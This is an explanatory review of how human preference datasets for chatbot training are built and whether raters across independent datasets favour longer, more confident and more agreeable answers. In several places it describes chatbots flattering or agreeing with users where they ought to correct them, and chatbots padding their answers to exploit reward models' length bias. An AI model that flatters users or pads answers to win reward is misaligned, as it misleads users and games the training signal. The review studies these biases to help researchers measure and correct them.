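# Rater biases toward length, confident tone and agreement across independent preference datasets

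## How preference data are made and what would count as a shared bias

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more answers and a label recording which answer a person chose. Chatbot developers use these datasets to train their systems to give the kinds of answers people choose, and to rank finished systems. The people who choose, called raters, may be paid annotators, volunteers voting on a website or users of a product.

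Much of the research on raters concerns three traits that can lead them to prefer an answer without making it better: length, confident tone and agreement with the user. Confident tone means assertive wording without hedges, whether or not the content is correct. Agreement becomes sycophancy when a chatbot agrees or flatters where it ought to correct or qualify. If only one group of raters favoured these traits, a developer could hire a different group, but if groups recruited separately by different organisations all favour them, a new vendor or more labels will not help much. These situations are hard to tell apart because datasets differ in more than their raters.

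### From a choice to a trained chatbot

Suppose a user asks whether cooked rice can go in the freezer. Answer A says yes in two sentences, advising the user to cool it quickly first and eat it within a month. Answer B opens by calling this a smart idea, replies "definitely", gives the same advice and adds a paragraph on containers and reheating. The rater picks B. The dataset stores this pairwise comparison as the prompt, the two answers and the letter B. It doesn't record the reason for the choice. The rater may have needed the reheating advice, liked the compliment, been swayed by the "definitely", or thought the longer text looked more careful.

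*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes how such labels are used to train a chatbot. Developers first fine-tune a language model on answers that people wrote as demonstrations. They then use raters' choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

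The step from choices to scores usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Adding ten points to both scores leaves these probabilities unchanged, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, pairwise data can only identify differences between scores. It is impossible to tell from the labels whether both answers were good or both were poor.

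Raters' biases carry over into the reward model's scores. If raters choose the longer of two equally useful answers 60% of the time, the best-fitting scores put the longer answer about 0.4 points ahead, and a chatbot can gain those points by padding its answers. Developers add a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, because it can otherwise exploit flaws in the reward model. The penalty limits how far the chatbot moves but doesn't remove the incentive to pad. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists what the single score has to reflect: helpfulness and honesty, but also tone, format, length, the annotator's psychology and culture, and the interface.

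Public rankings use the same formula but score each chatbot rather than each answer. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known example, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models.

### Prompts, answers and choices

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, break a preference dataset into three parts, which multiply together:

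P(prompt) × P(two answers, given the prompt) × P(choice, given the prompt and the answers)

Only the last factor describes the raters' judgment. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish measurable preferences, the ways in which the paired answers differ at all, from expressed preferences, the differences that predict which answer raters choose. A dataset cannot reveal a length preference if both answers in every pair are equally long, however strongly its raters feel about length.

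Suppose every extra 100 words adds half a point to the score raters give an answer. Other things being equal, they will choose the longer answer 73% of the time when two answers differ by 200 words, but only 51% of the time when they differ by 10. An analyst comparing a dataset of each kind might conclude that only the first group of raters prefers longer answers, even though the same people rated both.

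Average answer length differs widely between preference datasets. Chiang and colleagues report an average of 269 tokens (word fragments) in Chatbot Arena and 79 in HH-RLHF, an early dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) told the models in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to stay within 50 words, partly to stop length from confounding the ratings. A weak length preference in PRISM would therefore be poor evidence that its raters are indifferent to length.

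*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest demonstration that the answers matter on their own. The researchers kept the PRISM prompts fixed and replaced the human raters with an AI judge, a language model that picked whichever answer was closer to a stated value, such as traditional rather than secular values. They varied only the answers, using independent samples from a single model, the original answers from 21 models, or answers from a single model told to write four responses representing diverse values. They then trained chatbots on each version and measured how often each chatbot expressed the chosen value better than it had before this training. Win rates stayed near chance with the first two sets of answers but rose to roughly 70–90% with the deliberately varied ones. Zhang and colleagues compare the problem to asking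 people to choose when the option they want is missing.

Movva and colleagues note that annotators for the Community Alignment dataset received the same instruction as PRISM's participants, to start conversations guided by their values. Yet the model responses in PRISM vary in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question at all, while those in Community Alignment vary mostly in topic and content. This is most likely because PRISM sampled independently from 21 models, whereas Community Alignment prompted one model for varied responses. A trait such as refusal may therefore be easy to study in PRISM and nearly invisible in Community Alignment, regardless of which responses raters prefer.

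### The main human datasets

Six collections supply most of the evidence on rater biases.

HH-RLHF, the oldest of these datasets, comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and chose between two replies at each turn. In one part of the dataset they chose the more helpful reply, and in the other they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more *harmful* reply, so "chosen" has opposite meanings in the two parts.

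The Allen Institute for AI's MultiPref dataset has four labels for each pair of answers, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers (*ResponseRank*, 2025). The annotators judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness as well as overall preference (*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, 2025), and marked whether the better answer was significantly or only slightly better (*Diverging Preferences*, 2024). The prompts come from older collections, including Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, *Feedback Forensics*, 2025).

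Unlike the other datasets, Stanford Human Preferences used no hired raters. Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) inferred preferences from votes on the discussion site Reddit, according to Stanford's description of the dataset. Early comments collect more votes because more people see them, so the team kept only pairs in which the later comment had more votes than the earlier one.

| Dataset | Collector and date | Raters | Instruction | Who wrote the answers | Source |
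|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic, published 2022 | US workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk (about 80% of the data) and Upwork; later papers count 115 or 143 | Choose the more helpful and honest reply, or the more harmful one | Anthropic's own models, mostly with 52 billion parameters | Bai and colleagues |
| Chatbot Arena | LMSYS, a research organisation, from April 2023 | Volunteer visitors, about 90,000 by January 2024 | Vote for the better answer, a tie or "both are bad"; no rubric | More than 50 commercial and open models | Chiang and colleagues |
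| PRISM | Team led from Oxford, November–December 2023 | 1,500 people from the platform Prolific, born in 75 countries | Rate each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect"; no guidelines on what is good | 21 commercial and open models | Kirk and colleagues |
| MultiPref | Allen Institute for AI, in use by October 2024 | 227 experts and crowdworkers; platform not established | Judge three qualities and overall preference | Not established | *ResponseRank* |
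| Community Alignment | Meta, published 2025 | 3,603 paid annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, from an unnamed labelling platform | Choose the preferred answer of four | One model prompted for diverse values, plus a default Llama answer in the first turn | Zhang and colleagues |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Stanford, Reddit posts from before 2023 | Reddit users in 18 forums | None; votes supply the label | Reddit users | Ethayarajh and colleagues |

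The raters appear to come from separate pools, including crowdwork sites, a research panel, a commercial labelling platform, a public website and a discussion forum, though some people may belong to more than one. The datasets overlap more clearly in their prompts and answers. GPT-4 wrote answers for both Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and Meta's Llama models wrote answers for both Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. MultiPref reuses prompts from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, so any similarity between its results and theirs could partly reflect the shared prompts. Within HH-RLHF, some of the answers that workers compared also depended on earlier labels. For 52,000 of its helpfulness comparisons, Bai and colleagues had a model draft a batch of replies, usually 16, and used a reward model trained on the first round of choices to select which ones the workers saw.

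The number of labels also overstates the number of independent judgments. At an early stage of HH-RLHF, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data. A hundred thousand comparisons from such a group can show precisely what its members prefer, but give a much rougher estimate of what people in general prefer. On Reddit, vote totals are public. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that a high score attracts more votes, so the label may differ from what separate, private votes would produce. The differences that make their dataset the most independent of the six also make comparisons with it hard to interpret, because the answers, the audience and the way of voting all change at once.

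### When a preference is a bias

A rater bias here is a tendency to favor answers with a trait by more than the trait adds to their quality. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores is the difference in their quality plus b times the difference in the trait, where b is the bias. If an analysis omits quality or measures it badly, its estimate of b will include some of the effect of quality.

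Liu and colleagues use a comparison from PRISM as their running example. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source because such positions change. The rater preferred GPT-4. A simple tally would count this as a preference for the longer and less confident answer, but the obvious explanation is that Ramaphosa was president and Zuma was not.

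Traits are also correlated across whole datasets. In Chatbot Arena data, Findeis and colleagues found that when an AI judge marked an answer as more factually correct, it also tended to mark that answer as longer, better structured, richer in examples and more confident. They suspect that the judge's own biases exaggerate these links, but the links are plausible. So even if raters choose answers with a certain trait more often, that does not establish that they chose them *for* that trait.

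Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as a failure only when the model endorses something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted in that context. Confirming a true statement is a correct answer. Their approach therefore requires judging each claim a user makes before counting how often the agreeable answer was preferred.

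Some choices look like bias even without elaborate controls. Bai and colleagues told their workers that "lying isn't helpful", yet the workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. A dead link makes an answer look supported when it isn't. The rest of the reply may still have been better, so experiments that alter one trait at a time give stronger evidence. Length and tone are harder to classify as biases because people may simply enjoy a fuller or firmer answer, and whether that enjoyment counts as quality depends on what the developer is trying to build.

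### Three claims that need different evidence

Statements such as "human raters favour long, confident, agreeable answers" can mean that the bias appears on average across datasets, that it appears in every dataset, or that it is a fixed feature of human judgment. Writers often switch between these meanings without saying so.

The claim about the average is the most modest. It requires comparable estimates from several datasets, made with the same method, and a stated rule for weighting them. Weighting by number of pairs would give Stanford's 385,000 comparisons far more influence than MultiPref's 10,000. The claim can hold even if some datasets are exceptions. For example, effects of +12, +8 and −2 percentage points average +6 when weighted equally. This claim is also the most directly relevant to pooling, because combining datasets does not remove the bias they share.

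The claim that every dataset shows the bias needs evidence from each dataset, with enough data in each to rule out chance. One sound result in the opposite direction would refute it. Finding no effect is weaker evidence against it, because the trait may have barely varied among the answers, as with length in PRISM. Even if every public dataset showed the bias, that would not cover the labels that companies keep private.

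To show that a bias is fixed in human judgment, researchers would have to change the conditions (the instructions, the training, the time allowed, the reward for accuracy, the raters themselves) and find that the bias survives. Finding it in every existing dataset would not be enough, because raters in most of them work under similar conditions, comparing texts on a screen with little reason to check facts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the protocol shapes the role a rater adopts, so that a Chatbot Arena voter may pick a personal favourite, while a Community Alignment annotator may judge with values more explicitly in mind.

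Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on models whose versions never changed. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and their share for the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The rise appeared within individual voters as well as across the crowd. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. This suggests that voters' standard for an acceptable answer rose while their choices between answers held steady. That steadiness is compatible with a fixed bias, but it covers eight months on one website, and Chen and colleagues measured which model won, not how much weight voters gave to length, tone or agreement.

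## Length in separately collected datasets

Length is the easiest of the three traits to study, because a program can count the words in any dataset. The usual measure is the share of pairs in which the rater chose the longer answer. This is also the accuracy of a rule that always picks the longer answer. A share of 50% means knowing which answer is longer does not help predict the choice.

### Early counts

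In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. They hired labelers through the freelancing platform Upwork and the labelling services Scale and Lionbridge. Summaries had to be between 24 and 48 tokens long. Within that range, the models learned to write longer summaries than the human-written references because labelers preferred longer ones.

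To estimate how much of the models' success came from length, the team fitted a regression that predicted the labelers' choices from which systems had written the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the predicted win rate for summaries of equal length. This adjustment lowered the largest model's win rate against the references by about 5 points, to roughly 65%, so length explained perhaps a quarter of the model's lead over an even split.

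Stiennon and colleagues also compared pairs of summaries from the same model, so differences between models could not explain why the longer summary won. Labelers chose the longer summary 54% to 57% of the time for Reddit posts, depending on the model, and 62% of the time for CNN and Daily Mail articles. The researchers made some of the Reddit comparisons themselves and chose the longer summary 55.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for the labelers on summaries from the same model. The researchers' figure has a standard error of about 4 points, but there is no evidence here that the hired labelers were unusual.

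*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested the rule of always choosing the longer answer on three datasets. The rule matched 55.7% of the human labels in WebGPT, OpenAI's collection of long answers to open questions, and 59.6% of the labels in a set of technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the labels come from users' upvotes. It matched the most labels, 63.1%, in RLCD, where no human compared the answers. RLCD's creators prompted a model for good and bad answers, for instance by adding an instruction to be unhelpful, and labelled the answers accordingly. A length imbalance can therefore come from how the answers were written, even if no rater prefers longer ones.

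### Small imbalances in labels, large ones in models

The reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained were not much more accurate than the length rule, which was right 56% of the time. Their standard model correctly predicted 61.5% of the WebGPT choices and 70% of the Stack Exchange choices. On both datasets, the length rule alone achieved about half of the model's improvement over guessing.

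The reward models also relied on length far more than the labels seemed to warrant. When Singhal and colleagues scored eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72 for WebGPT and 0.55 for Stack Exchange. They traced this to how the models learned. A model remained nearly undecided on most training pairs, and in the few where it became confident, raters had mostly chosen the longer answer. When it was confidently wrong, it was usually because raters had chosen the shorter one.

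Chatbots trained on these scores gave longer answers. On WebGPT questions, the average length rose from 100 tokens to 230. Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and found that only 2% of the gain in reward came from better scores within a band. The rest came from moving to longer bands. On Stack Exchange, 53% of the gain came from within bands, partly because answers there were already near the length limit. In another test, the researchers dropped the reward model and rewarded the chatbot only for approaching a target length. The resulting WebGPT chatbot beat the untrained version in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for one trained on the full reward model. AI judges made these comparisons, and they may favour longer answers themselves.

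This amplification makes a wordy chatbot, or a reward model that scores long answers highly, poor evidence of how strongly raters prefer length. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, scored 4,000 answers and found a strong correlation between score and length. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined the HH-RLHF labels directly and found that chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, with so much overlap that length alone could not separate the two groups. These results can both be true, because the first describes the reward model's scores rather than the raters' choices.

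### Comparing the human datasets

In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which built AI substitutes for human annotators, people preferred the longer output 62% of the time and outputs containing lists 69% of the time. Since a list usually adds words, these two figures may partly measure the same preference.

*PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, found that human raters slightly preferred longer answers. This preference grew with the difference in length up to about 100 words, then weakened. AI judges favoured length a little less than the human raters did, and picked the longer answer about 60% of the time when the difference was 40 to 100 words.

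| Dataset | Whose choices | Longer answer chosen | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Workers from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge | 54–57% | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Summaries of news articles | Workers on the same project | 62% | Stiennon and colleagues |
| WebGPT | Human annotators | 56% | Singhal and colleagues |
| Stack Exchange | Users of the site, through upvotes | 60% | Singhal and colleagues |
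| AlpacaFarm | Human annotators | 62% | *AlpacaFarm* |

All of these figures are above 50%, and most are based on thousands of labels, so chance is an unlikely explanation. They come from at least three separate groups of raters. OpenAI ran both the summarisation project and WebGPT, so those two may have shared some raters.

The differences between the figures are harder to interpret. The Reddit and news counts come from a single labelling project, yet they differ by up to 8 points, more than the gap between WebGPT and AlpacaFarm. A change of task can therefore produce differences this large even if the raters have the same tastes. One reason may be the limit of 24–48 tokens on the Reddit summaries, which, like PRISM's 50-word limit, leaves little room for a length preference to show. The table therefore doesn't establish that AlpacaFarm's annotators like length more than WebGPT's.

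### Fourteen datasets, four human sources

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) has the broadest comparison, covering 14 preference datasets that researchers commonly download from Hugging Face. Chosen answers were generally longer than rejected ones, which Hu, Song and colleagues took as a sign of length bias in human labelling.

Judging by the origin of their labels, only four of these fourteen datasets record a new group of people choosing between answers. Together, the datasets are therefore weaker evidence of a shared tendency than fourteen separate groups of raters would be.

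| Origin of the labels | Datasets |
|---|---|
| People voted on, compared or scored the answers | Stanford Human Preferences, WebGPT, Chatbot Arena, HelpSteer |
| A model supplied the labels | UltraFeedback, a second version of UltraFeedback, Prometheus 2, ElixLatent, Policy1.4b |
| The dataset's makers decided in advance which kind of answer belonged on each side | A rewritten HH-RLHF, HC3 |
| Someone merged existing datasets | Preference 700K, PreMix, Combined |

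In the rewritten HH-RLHF, GPT-4 wrote new answers to replace the ones Anthropic's crowdworkers had chosen, so if the answers now marked as chosen are longer, that reflects how GPT-4 writes. It is the most misleading of these datasets, because its name suggests the crowdworkers' own choices. HC3 pairs answers from human experts with answers from ChatGPT, so its length difference also depends on who wrote the text. In Policy1.4b, a reward model trained on human preferences picked the winning answers, and Singhal and colleagues found that reward models can exaggerate a length preference.

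Merged datasets repeat labels from other collections, so counting them alongside their sources would count some choices twice. The two versions of UltraFeedback also overlap, and their ratings come from GPT-4 rather than people.

Even the four human sources differ in what their labels mean. HelpSteer's annotators scored answers, and later users of the data turned the scores into pairs. Reddit users voted on other people's comments. People directly compared two AI answers only in WebGPT and Chatbot Arena. Agreement across such different procedures would be stronger evidence than agreement across four near-identical ones, because a particular interface or set of instructions would be less likely to explain it.

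Hu and colleagues compare lengths rather than count how often the longer answer wins. A few very long winners can produce an average difference even where raters usually pick the shorter text. For example, if a rater chooses an answer that is 300 words longer in one pair and answers that are 20 words shorter in the next two, the chosen answers are about 87 words longer on average, although the shorter answer won two times out of three. The win count from Singhal and colleagues rules out this possibility for WebGPT. Length in Chatbot Arena votes needs separate treatment because some analyses of that site also adjust for which model wrote each answer.

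### Where length matters less, or not at all

The clearest exception comes from *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), for which OpenAI asked labelers to judge each summary relative to its own length. If one summary had 100 tokens and the other 200, labelers were to imagine that these were the writers' length limits and decide which writer had used theirs better. Under this instruction, length had an insignificant effect on judged quality. The project also capped the length of summaries and used different texts from the Reddit study, so the instruction may not fully explain the result. The study could also have missed a small effect. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people favour longer text whatever they are asked to judge.

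Labelers can also recognise an improvement that makes a text shorter. Stiennon and colleagues had some labelers edit summaries to improve them, then asked others to compare the edited and original versions without knowing which was which. They preferred the edited version 89% of the time when it was longer than the original and 76% of the time when it was shorter. The difference may reflect a taste for length, or adding a missing fact may usually improve a summary more than cutting a needless one. The team's largest reward model scored the shortened versions above the originals only about two-thirds of the time, although it matched people on the lengthened ones.

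Short answers seem to score higher when the goal is to avoid harm. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. Training a chatbot on those scores did not make its answers longer. They suggest that a short reply, such as a refusal, is often the harmless one. The reward model is an exception to the usual bias toward length, but the raters may not be. Workers marked the *more* harmful reply, so a model trained for harmlessness learns to favour the other one. The negative correlation probably reflects what counts as harmless, and it doesn't show that raters preferred short replies.

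The same data may help explain the weak length effect in HH-RLHF as a whole. If raters tend to prefer longer replies for helpfulness and shorter ones for harmlessness, an average over both parts will understate each tendency.

Very long answers lose some of their advantage too. PARIKSHA suggests that answers over 100 words longer than their rivals may often have contained gibberish, because the models wrote poorly in some of the languages tested. Hu and colleagues found a similar limit with GPT-4 as the judge. They asked GPT-4 for answers of various lengths and compared each with its ordinary answer, which averaged 364 words. Answers averaging 146 words won 21% of the time, and the win rate rose to 71% at 708 words before falling to 67% at 913. Because the judge was an AI, this supports the human result only by analogy.

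None of these cases is a general-purpose dataset in which people, asked simply for the better answer, consistently chose the shorter one. Recent work also gives little reason to think the issue has gone away. *compar:IA* (2026), on the French government's website for comparing chatbots, warns that some visitors may not read both answers carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting, but it does not measure this in the votes.

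### Is it the words or what they contain?

A longer answer may win because it is better. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three levels of quality for 30 realistic tasks, then asked practising lawyers to compare them. The lawyers picked the document designed to be better in 66.9% of comparisons. That document was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so they also picked the longer document about 67% of the time, a higher share than any in the table of human choices above. The lawyers may have recognised quality, preferred length, or both, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate these explanations.

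Stiennon and colleagues faced the same ambiguity with news articles. Labelers gave the first three sentences of an article an average score of 6.23 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for the human-written summary. The three sentences were about 50% longer. A regression predicted a score of 5.68 for them at the same length as the summary, so by this estimate length accounts for about 80% of the gap. The team then read the 20 comparisons in which labelers had most strongly preferred the three sentences. The labelers had good reasons for their choices, since the human-written summary left out a key point in 13 of the comparisons and contained information that was not in the article in 10. An adjustment for length can therefore remove credit that labelers gave an answer for covering more.

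Hu and colleagues try to pull these possibilities apart by dividing an answer's quality, as a judge perceives it, into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers whatever makes an answer acceptable regardless of its length, such as being correct, consistent and inoffensive. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. It is estimated with conditional entropy, which measures how much the answer contains that the question does not already determine. On this account, raters prefer longer answers because they tend to contain more information, not because of length itself.

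They tested the idea by changing one part while trying to hold the other steady, using 805 instructions and GPT-4 as the main judge. Answers pasted three times in a row were three times as long but had no added information, and they won less than half of their comparisons with the originals. Answers that were illogical, biased or full of irrelevant detail also won less than half, although their information mass was similar to that of the originals. To vary information, the researchers asked for concise or detailed answers. The concise ones won 16% of the time and the detailed ones 66%.

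A group of 25 technology professionals and researchers also judged the concise and detailed answers, preferring the concise version 11% of the time and the detailed one 62%. The pattern therefore holds for at least one group of people, though they have more expertise in language models than most paid annotators. The result for repeated answers is based on GPT-4's judgment. Asking for more detail can also change an answer's accuracy or organisation, so the separation is less clean than in the formula.

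Even a perfect separation would not settle whether the preference is a bias, because information is useful only if the reader needs it. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 voted for a long, redundant discussion, while people voted for a much shorter answer. Both answers contained information, but the longer one gave more than the question required.

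*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a trait as spurious if, once the prompt and the answer's other traits are known, the answer's true quality no longer depends on it. Applying this definition to length requires knowing the true quality, which preference labels do not measure. Suppose that every useful fact in a dataset takes exactly 40 words. A rater who awards one point per fact and a rater who awards one point per 40 words will then make identical choices, and no number of additional labels of the same kind would distinguish them. Only pairs in which word count is not proportional to the number of facts would do so, such as an answer and a padded copy of it.

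*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared pairwise preferences between clinical answers with scores for safety-critical qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness. The preferred answers were systematically longer, but preference and safety scores tended to move in opposite directions, for both short and long case descriptions. Greater clinical safety therefore cannot explain why the longer answers were preferred, though they may have been clearer or more complete in ways that a safety score does not capture.

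## Confident tone and other traits measured by one method across datasets

Confident tone, unlike length, is a matter of judgment. Researchers have measured it by searching for phrases such as "I'm certain" and "maybe", by asking an AI judge which of two answers sounds surer, and by using software to find whatever differences predict raters' choices. In most of the evidence, raters tend to pass over answers that hedge or deflect and usually pick the more confident of two answers, but it is less clear that they do so because of the tone.

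### Counting hedges

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) investigated why chatbots so rarely admit doubt. They had nine language models answer exam questions and state how sure they were. They then listed 76 strengtheners, such as "I'm 100% certain", and 105 weakeners, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", from the models' wording, and compared how often each type appeared in the chosen and rejected texts of four preference datasets: WebGPT, OpenAI's summary comparisons, HH-RLHF and Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise.

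Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and strengtheners in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones. These gaps are statistically significant but small. Each pair has one chosen and one rejected text, so a text with a weakener was the chosen one about 47% of the time, and a text with a strengthener about 48%. In direct comparisons, raters chose weakened texts 8% less often than strengthened ones and 9% less often than plain ones, which contain neither kind of phrase. But they also chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones.

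Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters have a bias against uncertainty but none in favour of certainty. This could still amount to a preference for confident tone if people read plain statements as confident. In a separate experiment, the team showed 25 people in the US the opening words of answers to hard questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on plain openings, such as "The answer is", nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings with a strengthener. When the opening contained a weakener, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. A plain sentence already sounds confident, so adding "I'm certain" makes little difference. If confident tone means assertive wording without hedges, the audit supports a mild preference for it.

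The audit is weaker evidence about separate groups of raters, because Zhou and colleagues pooled the four datasets and give no figures for each, so one large dataset could produce the whole effect. Judging by its name, Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise may not record human choices. However, simple counts may understate how much raters dislike hedging, because raters tend to choose longer texts, which have more room for hedges.

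OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, trained a reward model on these four datasets, and the model penalised hedges far more heavily than the labels suggest. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening words of an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengthened ones 0.82 and weakened ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these averages imply that a plain opening would beat a weakened one more than 99% of the time. Singhal and colleagues found a similar exaggeration with length. However, the test answers Zhou and colleagues used stopped before naming a city, so the scores may not reflect how the reward model treats complete answers.

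### One AI judge, three datasets

Findeis and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between datasets, because they measured the same 40 traits in the same way in MultiPref, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They used about 10,000 pairs from MultiPref, 10,000 English-language Arena conversations from June to August 2024, and about 8,000 PRISM conversations. Their toolkit, Feedback Forensics, works in three steps:

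1. An AI judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads each pair and picks the answer that shows a trait more, for example the one that makes more confident statements. It can also decide that the answers do not differ.
2. The software sets aside the pairs without a difference and counts how often the AI judge's pick was also the answer the human rater chose. It converts this share into Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. With chance set at one half, kappa = 2 × share − 1. A kappa of 0 means that the trait does not help predict raters' choices, and a kappa of 1 means that raters always chose the answer that showed the trait more.
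3. The software multiplies kappa by relevance, the share of pairs in which the AI judge saw a difference. Findeis and colleagues call the product strength.

The kappas for confident statements are 0.29 in MultiPref, 0.23 in Arena and 0.22 in PRISM. Reversing the formula (add 1, then halve) shows that the more confident answer won about 64%, 62% and 61% of the pairs in which the answers differed. None of the other 39 traits has such similar kappas across the three datasets.

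The table lists the strength of six traits as Findeis and colleagues report it, along with win rates converted from their kappas.

| The answer that… | Strength, MultiPref | Strength, Arena | Strength, PRISM | Win rate, MultiPref | Win rate, Arena | Win rate, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 68% | 58% | 64% |
| makes more confident statements | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 64% | 62% | 61% |
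| admits its limits or uncertainty more | 0.01 | −0.05 | −0.01 | 53% | 41% | 48% |
| agrees more with the user | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 52% | 66% | 56% |
| agrees with the user even if the user is wrong | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 32% | 64% | 46% |
| is more factually correct | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 76% | 68% | 76% |

Confidence has both its lowest strength and its highest win rate in MultiPref. Its strength is low because the AI judge detected a difference in confidence in only 22% of MultiPref pairs, compared with 43% in Arena and 44% in PRISM. The lower strength is therefore due more to the answers than to the raters. Strength is still useful for judging how much a trait matters to a dataset as a whole. In Arena, for example, the more offensive answer won 87% of the time, but the AI judge detected a difference in offensiveness in just 70 of 10,000 pairs.

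Setting chance agreement at one half also affects the results. The usual version of kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each party picks the first or second answer. In MultiPref, 77% of the human labels fall on the answer stored second, so the usual version would attribute much of the agreement to position and shrink the strength of conciseness from −0.29 to −0.06. Findeis and colleagues reject that correction because their AI judge saw the two answers in random order and could not have followed the stored order.

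The more verbose answer won 64% of the time in PRISM despite its 50-word limit, a higher rate than in Arena. Very short answers may explain part of this, since below 50 words the longer answer may often be the only one that addresses the question. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM raters strongly disliked answers consisting only of "yes" and preferred informative answers of several sentences to refusals or brief acknowledgments.

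Agreement with the user shows no such consistency. The more agreeable answer won 66% of the time in Arena but only 52% in MultiPref. When the AI judge classified the user as factually wrong, agreeing answers won most of the time in Arena and lost most of the time in MultiPref. The kappas are −0.36 in MultiPref, 0.29 in Arena and −0.08 in PRISM. They are based on 2% to 5% of pairs, or roughly 200 in MultiPref and 500 in Arena. With 200 pairs, chance would rarely move a win rate more than seven points from 50%, so it is unlikely to explain the reversal, but mislabelling might. The AI judge had to identify both the user's mistake and the answer that agreed with it, and Findeis and colleagues did not check its labels for this trait against human ones.

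An answer can sound confident while stating what it does not cover. In MultiPref and PRISM, the more confident answer won more than 60% of the time, yet answers that admitted their limits still won about half the time. Arena voters, however, marked down answers that admitted their limits.

### Letting the data suggest the traits

A fixed list of traits will miss any preference not on it. Movva and colleagues therefore have software find the differences between answers first and describe them afterwards. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its content, and the researchers subtract one answer's numbers from the other's in each pair. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks each difference into a few simple features. It learns 32 features per dataset, and about four are active in a typical pair.

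GPT-5 next reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 further pairs, and the researchers keep only descriptions that match the feature better than chance. Finally, they estimate how each feature relates to raters' choices with a logistic regression:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in word count)

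Here σ is the S-shaped function used in the Bradley-Terry model, and β measures the feature's link to the choice with length held equal. To make β easier to interpret, the researchers convert it into the difference in win rate between answers that show the feature more than their rival and answers that show it less. A difference of −14 percentage points means that answers showing more of the feature win about 43% of the time, while those showing less win about 57%. Kappa uses the same scale, so a kappa of 0.22 is a difference of 22 points.

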